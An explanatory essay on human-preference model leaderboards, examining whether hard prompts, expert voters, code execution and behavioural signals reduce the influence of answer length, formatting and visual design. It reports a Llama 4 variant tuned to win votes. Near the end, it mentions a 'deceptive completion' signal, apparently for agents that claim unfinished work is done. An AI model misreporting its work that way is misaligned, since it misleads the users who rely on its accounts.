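The topics do not match the hard category either. The lettuce recipe qualifies as a hard prompt, yet it would probably count as practical guidance, where formatting helps most. The hard category could therefore mix questions where style matters little with questions where it matters a lot, and a single coefficient would average them. Voters' taste in style may also change with the topic rather than weaken. For example, complex language made an answer more attractive in maths and coding, but less attractive in most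 requests for practical guidance.

The August 2024 ranks also may not apply to today's models. In Caoui's data, the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens between the two periods studied, the number of bold passages rose from about 6 to 18, and the share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%. Voters on hard prompts now see much more formatting than they did when LMSYS made its comparison. The effect of style on the ranking could have grown, or shrunk because most models now write this way.

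### A different order is not a less stylish one

The Hard Prompts category changed the ranking from the start. On the English leaderboard of May 2024, Meta's small Llama-3-8B performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues reported that it dropped well below that version on hard English prompts. Claude 3 Opus also overtook the larger Llama-3-70B on those prompts.

Hard prompts can change the order of two models even if voters care about style exactly as much as before, so the Llama 3 result may not reflect a correction for style, even though the model had a chatty manner. Suppose model A's style is always worth 20 points with voters. On easy prompts, models A and B give equally good answers, so A leads by 20 points. On hard prompts, B's answers are better by 100 points, so B leads by 80 even though A's style is still worth 20.

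When models differ more in capability, a given advantage in style overturns fewer comparisons. But this benefit disappears when models are equally capable on hard prompts too, and leaderboard readers most need help choosing between such models.

Results for Llama-3-70B, the larger Llama 3 model, show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to score the prompts from 1,000 battles on the same seven criteria. As the scores rose, Llama-3-70B's win rate against the other top models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s in percent. A fall from 58% to 42%, for example, would equal about 110 Arena points. It did best on open-ended writing and worst on technical tasks such as maths.

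LMSYS also found that Llama 3's answers were friendlier, more conversational and more likely to contain exclamation marks than its opponents' answers. These traits appeared more often in the battles it won, though the differences were small. Perhaps voters with hard questions had less patience for a cheerful tone, or perhaps Llama 3 gave worse answers to hard questions. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the effect of tone on easy and hard prompts, but LMSYS reported only the effect across all prompts.

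The August 2024 ranks show that style still affected results on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus, which had gained from the switch to hard prompts in May, rose another seven places in that category when LMSYS controlled for style. Controlling for length alone produced the same rise.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The models of 2024 differed in style partly by accident, but in April 2025 Meta put a model on the leaderboard that it had adapted to please voters, which is a harder test for any remedy. The model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised its Arena score of 1417 in the launch announcement but released a different version to the public. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted both the announcement and a statement in which LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

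The experimental model ranked 2nd overall without style control and 5th with it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview excerpted by Willison that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top.

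Style control lowered the experimental model by three places, while the released version ranked 30 places below it. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a small difference in score can span many ranks in the middle of the table. But most of the gap between the versions seems to have remained after the correction for length and markdown. Emojis are unlikely to explain the rest, because Chen and colleagues found that they had almost no effect on votes. The tuning may have made the answers more appealing in ways that the control does not measure, or a single coefficient may have been too small for such extreme differences in length. Some of the gap may also reflect a real improvement in the quality of the answers.

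The ranks that The Decoder reported cover all prompts, so they don't show how much of the advantage remained on hard ones. If about a third of the 2,000 published battles involved hard prompts, they would give the model's win rate on those prompts to within about four percentage points, or 26 Arena points. That win rate depends on which opponents the model faced, so its expected win rate against them would have to be calculated from their scores on hard prompts. The same calculation for the released version would then show whether Meta's tuning gained fewer points on hard prompts than on easy ones.

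The filter is unlikely to stop this kind of tuning. It selects questions, not answers, so a model that Meta has trained to write long, lively replies can also write them for hard prompts. The seven criteria are public, so a developer can collect prompts that meet them and train on what voters prefer there. A tuned model would lose its advantage only where voters notice that the content is worse, and on many hard prompts, people who don't already know the subject would find that difficult.

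## Do expert prompts or expert voters look past style?

On many hard prompts, a voter has to know the subject to notice a mistake, so some arenas look for votes from experts. One way is to keep only the prompts that sound as if an expert wrote them and assume that the writers know enough to judge the answers, as LMArena did in November 2025 with Arena Expert. Another is to find out who the voters are, which takes more work. Groups that have tried this define an expert in very different ways, from anyone with a degree to researchers who vote on questions about the scientific literature.

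### How LMArena selects expert prompts

Arena has described the prompts behind its Expert leaderboard in two ways. According to its changelog, they stand out for their reasoning depth and specificity. But on a help page updated in March, Arena (2026) attributes them to "expert contributors", and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which analyses data from December 2025, also attributes them to expert users.

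According to LMArena's launch post, *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reads each prompt, without the answers, and judges whether its reasoning and framing look like those of an expert in that domain. Nobody checks who wrote the prompt, so the "expert contributors" are anonymous visitors whose prompts the model labeled as expert. LMArena expects these labels to be looser and noisier than labels from hired experts.

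About 70% of the expert prompts also count as hard. The rest are mostly advanced questions on non-technical subjects. The expert filter drops many practical questions that count as hard, such as one about algae in an aquarium and another about start and end dates in Python.

On Arena, the visitor who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, but the published examples suggest that an expert-sounding prompt is only weak evidence that the voter is an expert. One visitor asked for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its role in proving the existence of Nash equilibria, a central concept in game theory. A mathematician could judge the answers but would have little need to ask. A student meeting the theorem for the first time could write the same prompt, and might have to judge the proof by how clear it looks. Another visitor described a misunderstanding between a track crew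 and a railway controller and asked which communication problems and biases could have contributed. Either a safety investigator or someone doing coursework could have written that prompt.

Data from Scale AI, which knows its users' job titles, show that a prompt's topic is a poor guide to its writer's profession. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, found that healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the health questions on the company's chat platform. Their share was highest, at 24%, for questions about the clinical treatment of severe psychiatric and behavioural disorders. Legal professionals wrote 17% of the requests for pleadings, motions and briefs, and technology professionals wrote half of the questions about managing large-scale computing infrastructure.

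LMArena's selection with DeepSeek-V3 also depends on how a prompt is framed, so it may be better than one based on topic alone. But it would have to be much better for specialists to cast most of the votes on expert prompts.

### Eight occupational leaderboards

At the same time, LMArena launched leaderboards for eight occupational fields: medicine, law and government, mathematics, the sciences, business and finance, software, writing and language, and media and entertainment. These are among the largest of 23 fields that LMArena adapted from the US government's classification of occupations. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each prompt to any number of them.

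The labels on the occupational leaderboards describe only what a prompt is about, although the names suggest that professionals do the voting. These leaderboards also include ordinary prompts, so they are even further from a panel of experts than Arena Expert is. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the top models in medicine, although it lost more points than any other model when LMArena compared the Hard and Expert rankings. If Arena's visitors resemble Scale AI's users, about nine in ten health questions come from people who do not work in healthcare. The medical leaderboard would then mostly reflect laypeople's preferences, including any for a reassuring tone or a tidy layout.

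### A wider spread on expert prompts

Restricting the votes to expert prompts changes the ranking. LMArena compared the scores of 139 models on general and expert prompts, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1465. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 and Grok had 1440. Opus would therefore win slightly less than half of its battles with Grok on general prompts, but 65% on expert prompts.

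Style control was on for both lists, so comparing them does not show that votes on expert prompts depend less on style. To test that, LMArena would have to turn style control off for both lists and check whether models' ranks change less on the expert list.

LMArena attributes the larger gaps to experts' higher standards, but harder tasks would have the same effect even if the voters were the same. The pattern across the 139 models fits the harder-task explanation. Models that reason before they answer gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9. Google's open-source Gemma models lost between 33 and 70 points.

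In the launch post, LMArena measured the spread more carefully by drawing 20 random samples from the overall votes and 20 from the hard votes, each the same size as the expert set, so that small samples could not explain differences in spread. The top 30 models spanned an average of 56 points in the overall samples and 66 in the hard samples, compared with 84 in the expert set.

The wider range could even coincide with a stronger effect of style. Bradley-Terry scores depend on how consistently people vote, and random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose a third of voters on ordinary prompts click at random, while everyone with an expert prompt votes carefully. A model that wins 70% of its battles on expert prompts would win 63% on ordinary ones, even if the tasks were equally hard. An answer that wins 58% of its battles on expert prompts because of its length would win 55% on ordinary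 ones. In points, the gap between the models and the advantage of length would both be about 50% larger on expert prompts.

Claude Opus 4.5 is also an extreme example. Its gain of 85 points was the largest of all 139 models, and the largest of many noisy gains usually includes some luck. LMArena had added it to the text leaderboard only five days before the date of the data, and new models have few expert votes. In the launch post, the expert score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about a month old, had an interval of ±36. Opus's true gain may therefore be a little smaller than 85 points, but chance is unlikely to account for a gap of 105 points.

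LMArena also compared its expert ranking with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and found the two largely consistent. Five models appear in both. The rankings put nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order if OpenAI tested the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, and seven if it tested the ordinary version. This is mildly encouraging, but five models is a very small sample. GDPval also relies on human experts, and both groups of experts may prefer well-presented work.

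### Do educated voters ignore length?

Scale AI has more information about the voters on its Showdown leaderboard. It verifies them, allows each of them one account and infers their education from their résumés. In September 2025, it reported that 88.6% had a college degree, though the report's definition of this group includes people still enrolled in college.

These voters favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while the shorter answer won 20%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties. Without them, the longer answer won about 77% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 210 Arena points.

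Some of that lead may reflect the strength of the models that write at length, so Scale AI also controlled for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers on average. With the control, Pro fell from 1st place to 4th and Flash from 5th to 10th, out of 13 models. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 2nd place to share 1st.

A largely well-educated group of voters still produced a ranking that depended on length. But a degree doesn't make someone an expert on every question they ask. A lawyer who asks about a rash knows as little as most other patients. Most of the Showdown prompts were also everyday ones. Scale AI rated the majority at 3 or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, meaning school or undergraduate knowledge is enough to answer them, and only 12.4% were about coding.

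### Voters in their own profession

Gu and colleagues came closer to testing expertise. They sorted Scale AI's voters into 12 professions and analysed the battles from about 108,000 prompts. They then compared a regression with style control to one that also included the voter's profession. Adding profession improved the fit by more than chance would explain. The test statistic was 393, whereas a variable with no effect would give about 209 on average. When they also controlled for the topic of the prompt, the statistic fell to 305, so about half of the apparent effect of profession came from what people in different jobs ask about.

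The remainder suggests that professionals and laypeople prefer different models even within the same broad topic. Gu and colleagues looked more closely at 32,535 battles about coding tasks and found that software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did.

The engineers may have noticed better code, but they may also have asked for different things, since their technology questions concerned infrastructure and security more often than other users' did. Professionals also ask harder questions in their own field. Gu and colleagues rated 61% of medical professionals' health prompts and 51% of legal professionals' law prompts as highly difficult. Choosing expert voters therefore changes both who votes and what they ask, and either could produce a different ranking.

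The study does not report whether length or formatting had less influence on professionals. Scale AI could use its existing data to check, by estimating the length coefficient separately for engineers and for everyone else on coding prompts of similar difficulty. If engineers cast a fifth of those 32,535 votes, their coefficient would have a margin of error of about ±0.05, or slightly more after accounting for ties, which would be small enough to detect a fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Other researchers cannot run this test because Scale AI does not share the votes behind its rankings.

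### Answers with deliberate errors

In an ordinary arena, nobody knows which answer deserved to win. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) avoided this problem by deliberately including mistakes in some answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 ways each. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

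Every version met every other version in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowd consisted of 377 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They all had strong track records and had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions, and took about two minutes for each. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings:

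| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

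The crowd rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, by 1025 to 970. Some of those errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The experts preferred the short correct answers, by 1029 to 892. At these ratings, the long answer would beat the short one 58% of the time with the crowd and 31% with the experts.

The experts still favored longer answers, however. Across the six kinds of answer, the long version scored an average of 93 points higher than the short one with the crowd, and 154 points higher with the experts. The experts differed from the crowd mainly in how much weight they gave to accuracy. Several major errors lowered an answer's score by about 50 points with the crowd and 234 with the experts, averaged over both lengths. Length therefore mattered almost twice as much as major errors to the crowd, but only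 about two-thirds as much to the experts.

These ratings do not prove that experts like length more than the crowd does. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so any of their ratings could be off by 100 points. When Wu and Aji counted how often each group chose the longer answer, the experts showed the weakest preference for length. The evidence that the experts cared more about accuracy is stronger, because at both lengths their ratings fell with each step from a correct answer to one with major errors.

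Preferring the longer of two correct answers is also reasonable if it contains more useful detail. GPT-4 wrote a separate answer for each length, so the long versions could include advice that the short ones lacked. The experiment therefore controls for accuracy better than for content.

Wu and Aji's experts had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but were not specialists, and the study deliberately left out questions that need specialist knowledge. Its results therefore compare educated readers with paid online workers. The experts may have caught more errors because they took more care, in which case anyone with enough time and motivation could do the same.

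Just asking people to consider accuracy did not have this effect. When judges in a second version of the test rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, Wu and Aji found no significant improvement in the crowd's judgments. Voters can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed, however the question is worded.

### How much does agreement with experts prove?

The crowd and the experts in this experiment agreed barely more than would be expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the original Chatbot Arena study, by contrast, the crowd agreed with fact-checking graduate students in 73% to 83% of cases.

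The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Chiang and colleagues reported raw agreement, which is high whenever one model wins most of the battles. The two experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 89% and 87% of cases. Leaving ties aside, a voter who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with them at about the same rates. The actual voters agreed with the first expert in 73% of these battles and with the second in 78%.

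Even if the crowd and the first expert had voted independently, each favoring GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 75% of the time. In the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd agreed with one expert about 7 percentage points more often than independent voting would produce, and with the other about 12 points more often. Ties make these calculations approximate, and the sample is small, but the agreement rates are weak evidence about whether the crowd notices the same things as an expert. They are even weaker evidence about votes between evenly matched models, where style is most likely to decide the outcome.

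### Arenas for researchers and clinicians

Some arenas are built for specialists from the start. Clinicians compare medical answers on MedArena, and LMArena (2025) announced a partnership with DataTecnica on BiomedArena, which covers biomedical research. A specialised subject will attract some specialised questions, but an arena gets expert votes only if its operators recruit experts or check who is voting.

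For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited researchers to compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. The first phase involved 102 researchers from natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. For each question, the system retrieves 30 passages from scientific papers and gives the same passages to two models, which write long answers with citations. The researcher who asked the question then votes. Zhao and colleagues had collected 20,832 votes by the time of their analysis.

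This arrangement fixes some of the problems with Arena Expert, because researchers bring questions from their own work and can compare the answers with papers they may already know. But they may also ask about a neighbouring field because they don't know it. A chemist who wants an overview of a statistical method is closer to a well-educated layperson than to an expert.

SciArena also standardizes formatting before anyone votes. Zhao and colleagues instruct every model to write plain text without markdown, and a second language model then makes the formatting consistent. Voters therefore cannot choose an answer for its headers or bold text. An arena for the general public could do the same, since this doesn't require expert voters. The drawback is that answers lose formatting that helps the reader, such as a table or a list of steps, though Zhao and colleagues note that bullet points and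 emojis are uncommon in scientific writing.

Even when answers are shown in plain text, their length and citations may influence votes, and Zhao and colleagues use a version of style control to estimate the effects of features such as length. These estimates need careful interpretation even when the voters are researchers, because voters may prefer a longer answer for its content. In a small user study, four researchers each spent an hour with SciArena and several commercial tools, and found that the commercial research agents' longer reports sometimes contained more useful information for exploratory questions.

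Researchers may therefore choose long answers for their content more often than general visitors do. If so, style control will remove more deserved credit from an expert ranking than from a general one.

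## Do coding and web-development arenas remove style or replace it with visual design?

Most people can check a computer program more easily than a medical answer, because they can run it and see what it does. Coding arenas differ widely in how much they make use of this. In the Coding category of Arena's text leaderboard, voters read the code along with the model's explanation. In WebDev Arena and its successor, Code Arena, they use a finished web application. In Copilot Arena, programmers choose between two pieces of code while working on their own projects. The features of an answer that can influence the vote therefore differ from one arena to another.

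### Reading code in the text arena

The Coding category selects battles by their prompts, as the Hard Prompts category does. Voters see ordinary chat answers, so a model can still win votes with a longer explanation, headers and bold text.

Many answers to coding prompts consist largely of prose. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Copilot Arena* that only 40% of the coding prompts on Chatbot Arena contained any code, and that people also asked for explanations of code or for a suitable command.

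Reading a program is a poor way to judge whether it works. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct because they had not run it. A visitor to the text arena can copy both programs and run them elsewhere, but that takes much more effort than voting on how the code reads.

Style control can correct the Coding ranking for length and markdown, but a token count doesn't show whether a response is longer because its explanation is wordy or because its program handles more cases.

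The category has also included prompts unrelated to programming. In October 2025, LMArena removed those that merely looked like code, such as text written in markdown. It also applied the new rule to old votes, which made the category smaller and, it says, more accurate. People who write prompts in markdown may also expect formatted answers, so the change could have affected how much style matters in the category, but the changelog doesn't compare the rankings before and after.

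The Coding category is easy to confuse with the web-development leaderboard. Arena's changelog lists the two separately and records the web-development leaderboard's move to Code Arena, but Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes WebDev Arena and calls it a subset of the text arena.

### Using the application

The Chatbot Arena team opened WebDev Arena in December 2024, and Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues described it in a launch report, *WebDev Arena*, in early 2025. A user asks for an application, such as a simple chess game, and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both side by side, and the user tries them before voting.

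Every model received the same system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request), which required it to return only code. Voters therefore saw a running application instead of prose. An answer could no longer win through headers, bold text or a long explanation.

But the system prompt also encouraged models to compete on appearance. It described the model as an expert programmer "who is also a great UI/UX designer" (a designer of user interfaces) and asked for a consistent colour palette and good spacing. Models received these instructions even when the user only wanted a calculator.

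An application's colours, fonts, spacing and animation can change without changing what it does, so they are style features in the same sense as headers and bold text. All the applications had to use the same styling toolkit, Tailwind, which may have limited the visual differences a little. Willison (2024), in *WebDev Arena*, remarked that the site was really a benchmark of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, the tools the system prompt required.

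However, visual design was often part of the task. Website design made up 15.3% of the prompts, games 12.1% and copies of existing sites and apps 11.6%. An ugly portfolio page is a poor answer to a photographer who wants to attract clients, but in a mortgage calculator the colours matter much less than a correct monthly payment.

Arena's launch report analysed 103,096 votes. Many came from sample prompts on the site's main screen, and removing the repetitions left 61,473 votes. The ranking stayed the same apart from a few minor swaps, so the sample prompts had not distorted it much.

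Voters picked no winner in 26% of battles, compared with 35% in Chatbot Arena. "Both bad" votes made up 18% of all votes, which leaves about 8% for ordinary ties. The report concludes that applications are much easier to tell apart than chat answers.

Visible failures explain part of this. Some models relied on software libraries that did not exist, and others wrote code that would not compile. Llama 3.1 had the most of these failures. According to Epoch AI, WebDev Arena still showed the faulty applications to voters. Voters therefore saw that the code did not work, though it might have looked convincing in a chat window, especially with a confident explanation.

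It is less clear what decided the vote when both applications worked. Differences in appearance would also make two applications easy to tell apart and reduce ties. The launch report sorts prompts by topic and examines why applications failed, but not why voters preferred one working application to another.

The format in which models had to return their code also affected the scores, although voters never saw it. The operators required a fixed data format so that the code would run reliably, but the models they tested scored between 13 and 89 points higher without it. Standardising how models submit their work can therefore change the quality of that work, so a WebDev score describes a model in a particular setup. In 2026, Arena began to list some OpenAI models on Code Arena together with the software that runs them as coding agents.

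### What a short trial reveals

Suppose a user asks for an application that tracks household spending. Application A has animated charts and attractive colours, but its total does not fall when the user deletes an expense. Application B is a plain grey table whose total is always right. The user enters the rent and a grocery bill in each, sees the correct total in both, and votes for A because it looks better.

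To find the fault in A, a voter has to delete an expense and check the total again. Suppose 20% of voters do this and all of them vote for B, while 70% of the others vote for A because of its looks. A then wins $0.8 \times 0.7$, or 56%, of its battles, which is a lead of 42 Arena points. Without the fault, A would have won 70%, a lead of 147 points. A still wins most of its battles unless more than 29% of voters find the fault.

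If the button for adding an expense did nothing, nearly every voter would notice, and A would lose almost every time. Running a program therefore exposes faults in the functions that voters try first. It is less likely to reveal a form that accepts impossible dates or a list that disappears when the user reloads the page. Clicking through an application would not show that it stores passwords without encrypting them.

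Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena on top of Chatbot Arena so that users could run the models' code, and they recorded users' clicks and keystrokes. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In applications built with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, sessions averaged six clicks and 12 keystrokes.

That is enough to add two expenses and perhaps delete one. If every session longer than 30 seconds revealed the fault in the spending tracker and no shorter session did, 28% of voters would find it, and A would still win 50.4% of its battles. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each session is one vote. Some of the platform's users were recruited volunteers who had instructions, and casual visitors may test less.

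People can move from function to appearance within a session, as an example from Zhuo and colleagues shows. A user asked for an event planner and tested it by filling in the form and creating an event. The user then complained that the page looked boring and asked for many more emojis, fun graphics and exciting colours. A model could follow this second request only by changing the style, so a control for emojis or colour would have penalised the better answer.

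### Votes with and without execution

BigCodeArena's ranking includes only votes from conversations in which code ran, so it doesn't show how much running the code helps voters. Researchers could measure this by showing the same pairs of programs to two groups, one that sees only the code and one that can run it.

Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict about 4,700 human votes. The models chose between A, B and a tie, which included "both bad". They first saw only the code. In a second test, they also saw the results of running it, such as error messages and screenshots.

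The results improved the predictions of 13 of the 15 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% correct to 63.8%. But the open model InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, perhaps because it couldn't use the additional information well.

These gains don't show that people judge more accurately when they can run code. The human voters had already seen the programs run, so similar information should help the models predict the votes, whatever those votes were based on. A screenshot, for example, can show a failure as well as which page looks nicer.

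The gains for different kinds of task are more informative. These are the averages for the 13 models that improved overall:

| Kind of task | Gain from seeing the results, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Diagrams | 13.7 |
| Scientific computing | 6.9 |
| Problem solving | 6.8 |
| Games | 5.4 |
| Web design | 3.4 |
| Creative coding | 2.9 |

In Zhuo and colleagues' data, the gains in problem solving were twice as large as those in web design, although they describe the problem-solving gains as relatively small. Problem-solving programs often produce only text or numbers, so voters can mainly judge from the output whether the program works. The gains therefore suggest that voters paid attention to whether programs worked, at least on tasks with little visual design to judge.

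The small gain in web design doesn't show that voters ignored appearance. The screenshots showed only the initial page, so the models couldn't check whether the buttons worked, and they may be bad at predicting what people find attractive. They may also infer much of a page's appearance from its code.

Zhuo and colleagues also had two experienced programmers rejudge 470 of the battles. The programmers had to run all the code and could take up to ten minutes. One agreed with the original voters in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%. Cohen's kappa between the programmers and the voters was 0.61 and 0.72, compared with 0.08 between the crowd and the experts in Wu and Aji's study.

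However, the original voters included 15 volunteers with programming experience, seven of whom had PhDs. These volunteers may have cast a large share of the votes, because they had to hold conversations with at least two exchanges and the ranking excludes shorter ones. The high agreement may therefore come from the voters' knowledge as well as from running the code.

Shared taste could also raise the agreement, since an experienced programmer may like an attractive page as much as anyone else. Many of the disagreements arose when both programs ran but handled input, error messages or the order of steps differently. People may easily agree that a program has crashed but disagree about which of two working programs is better.

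Comparisons with automatic tests also leave the question open. The BigCodeArena ranking has a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which checks Python programs against tests, and 0.68 with the Coding category of Chatbot Arena. But BigCodeArena ranked only ten models, so the true correlation with BigCodeBench could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The tasks also differ, so a low correlation would not prove that voters had chosen the prettier program.

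BigCodeArena let voters optionally rate programs on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design, in addition to choosing an overall winner. If enough voters did so, researchers could select the battles in which one program was rated more correct and the other was rated higher for interface design, and count how often the more correct program won. This would still miss faults that the voters had not found.

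### Code Arena has no visible style correction

Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena on 12 November 2025. Models now work as agents that plan the work, create and edit files, and revise the application in several steps. Users can watch the models build the application before they vote. LMArena started the new leaderboard without the old votes because the two systems produced applications under different conditions.

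Visual design is one of Code Arena's official criteria. Arena wrote in its launch post that voters assess functionality, usability and fidelity to the request "as well as design, taste, and aesthetics". An attractive application can therefore legitimately beat a plain one, but this means the ranking does not measure programming ability alone.

LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had 59,038 votes on 11 December, a month after the fresh start. By 9 January, the leaderboard (2026) had 95,449 votes, and the first model led the eighth by 114 points, a gap at which it would win about 66% of their battles. Voters clearly distinguished between the models, but the gap doesn't show whether they preferred the first model's programming or its design.

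Arena has since added more kinds of applications. In February 2026, it split the leaderboard into HTML, for applications that fit in a single document, and React, for larger ones with several files that must work together. Comparing the two could reveal models that design attractive pages but struggle with complex programs, since they should do worse on React.

A leaderboard for building websites from images followed in April. If the user supplies a picture of the page they want, it specifies the colours and layout, so voters can judge some of the design by how accurately it matches the picture rather than by taste.

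In July, Arena added a leaderboard for full-stack applications, which combine a user interface with a server that may store data or manage accounts. These tasks require more programming but leave more room for hidden faults. An online shop could display an order correctly but save it to the wrong customer's account, and a voter who tried the shop as a single customer would not notice.

None of these changes corrects for appearance, and Code Arena's published methods include no style control. Arena's launch post says the team checks whether changes to the site affect how people vote and compensates for any effects, but it doesn't mention controlling for visual design. In May 2026, Arena introduced corrections for a model's position and organisation, but these cover the text, vision, search and document rankings, not Code Arena.

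The text arena's style control would not be much use here, because it counts features of a written answer. A control for visual design would need other features, such as the number of colours, icons and animations, or a vision model's rating of a screenshot. Like a control for length, it could remove deserved credit if models that write better programs also design better pages.

An experiment would avoid this problem, and it would be easier with applications than with prose because a programmer can change an application's colours, fonts and spacing without changing what it does. Researchers could give users two versions that work identically but look different, and count how often the more attractive one wins. They could also give users two versions that look the same, one with a fault, and count how often the correct one wins.

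Together, the two tests would show how much appearance and a given fault affect votes. If the attractive version won 70% of the votes in the first test and the correct version won 60% in the second, good design would be worth 147 Arena points and avoiding the fault 70. The result would depend on the fault, so the second test should include both obvious faults and ones that users can find only by trying several functions.

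### Choosing code at work

Copilot Arena collects votes while developers write code. It is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and suggests how to continue or fill in the user's code. Two models each write a suggestion, and the extension shows one above the other in random order. The developer can press tab to accept the top suggestion, press shift and tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it.

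This leaves little room for the usual kinds of style, because the suggestions are code without headers, bold text or a friendly introduction, and the editor displays them in plain style. Length, comments and variable names can still make one suggestion more appealing than the other, but they also affect how useful the code is. A comment may help later readers of the program, and a longer suggestion may save typing or add unnecessary code.

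Developers also have more reason to choose carefully than visitors to a website, because the code goes into their own projects. But the extension records their choice before they run the code. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that users considered both suggestions, which is plausible for a few lines of code, but seven seconds is not long enough to test them properly.

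Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. If developers mostly accept short or simple suggestions, the ranking will reflect those cases more than difficult ones. Users were also less likely to accept anything when they waited longer. The extension waits for both models before showing their suggestions, so that the faster one doesn't gain an advantage.

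The resulting ranking of ten models correlated at 0.62 with the Coding category of Chatbot Arena and at 0.48 with its general ranking. Its correlations with three automatic coding benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the tasks. The benchmarks mostly contain self-contained exercises, while the developers were extending real projects. Another possible explanation is that voters in both arenas share preferences that have little to do with whether code works.

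Their data give some support to that explanation. When they compared work on websites and servers with the design of algorithms, 28 of the 90 win rates between models changed substantially. GPT-4o-mini, which had gained from style on Chatbot Arena, was one of the small models that tended to do better in other evaluations, especially automatic benchmarks, than in Copilot Arena. Style can't explain a better result on a benchmark that runs tests, so losing its stylistic advantage explains at most part of GPT-4o-mini's lower place in Copilot Arena.

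Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions could record whether accepted code remains in the project. That would capture some faults that developers discover after voting. The measure would still be imperfect, because programmers delete good code when their plans change and keep bad code when they overlook a fault.

### Scoring behaviour instead of votes

Arena took a step in this direction in June 2026 with Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks they carry out for users. Its scores draw on behaviour recorded during the work, such as whether the user downloads a file, expresses disapproval or asks the model to try again. Users don't have to compare two answers side by side, but some of these signals still depend on style.

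Downloads and complaints depend on what the user believes, unlike failed commands, which leave a trace on the computer whether or not the user finds the model convincing. If an agent produces a spreadsheet with a wrong formula and summarizes it confidently, the user may download the file and never complain. In October, Arena added a ranking called the Alignment Index, which includes signals for false attribution and "deceptive completion". The second presumably covers agents that claim to have finished work when they haven't.

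Behavioural signals can also measure the wrong thing, as two corrections to them in the autumn of 2026 showed. The first concerned Steerability, which was meant to measure how well a model follows the user's corrections. The original score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes received no credit.

Under the old method, a model that made two mistakes in 100 turns and fixed one of them when asked would have had a success rate of 50%. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 16 would have had a rate of 80%, even though users had to correct it ten times as often. On 30 September, Arena began to assess every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts. Repeated corrections still count more heavily than a single correction that the model resolves at once.

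The second correction concerned Bash Recovery, a score named after Bash, a common program for entering commands on a computer. The score measured how many turns an agent needed to recover after a command failed, so it again gave no credit to an agent whose commands all worked. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure.

The software for detecting failures followed simple rules that sometimes counted correct tests and searches without results as failures. The rules also missed some errors when an agent had joined several commands together. On 12 October, Arena replaced them with a language model that evaluates each command's purpose and outcome. It also renamed the signal Bash Reliability and now measures failures per command. Many models' rankings changed as a result.

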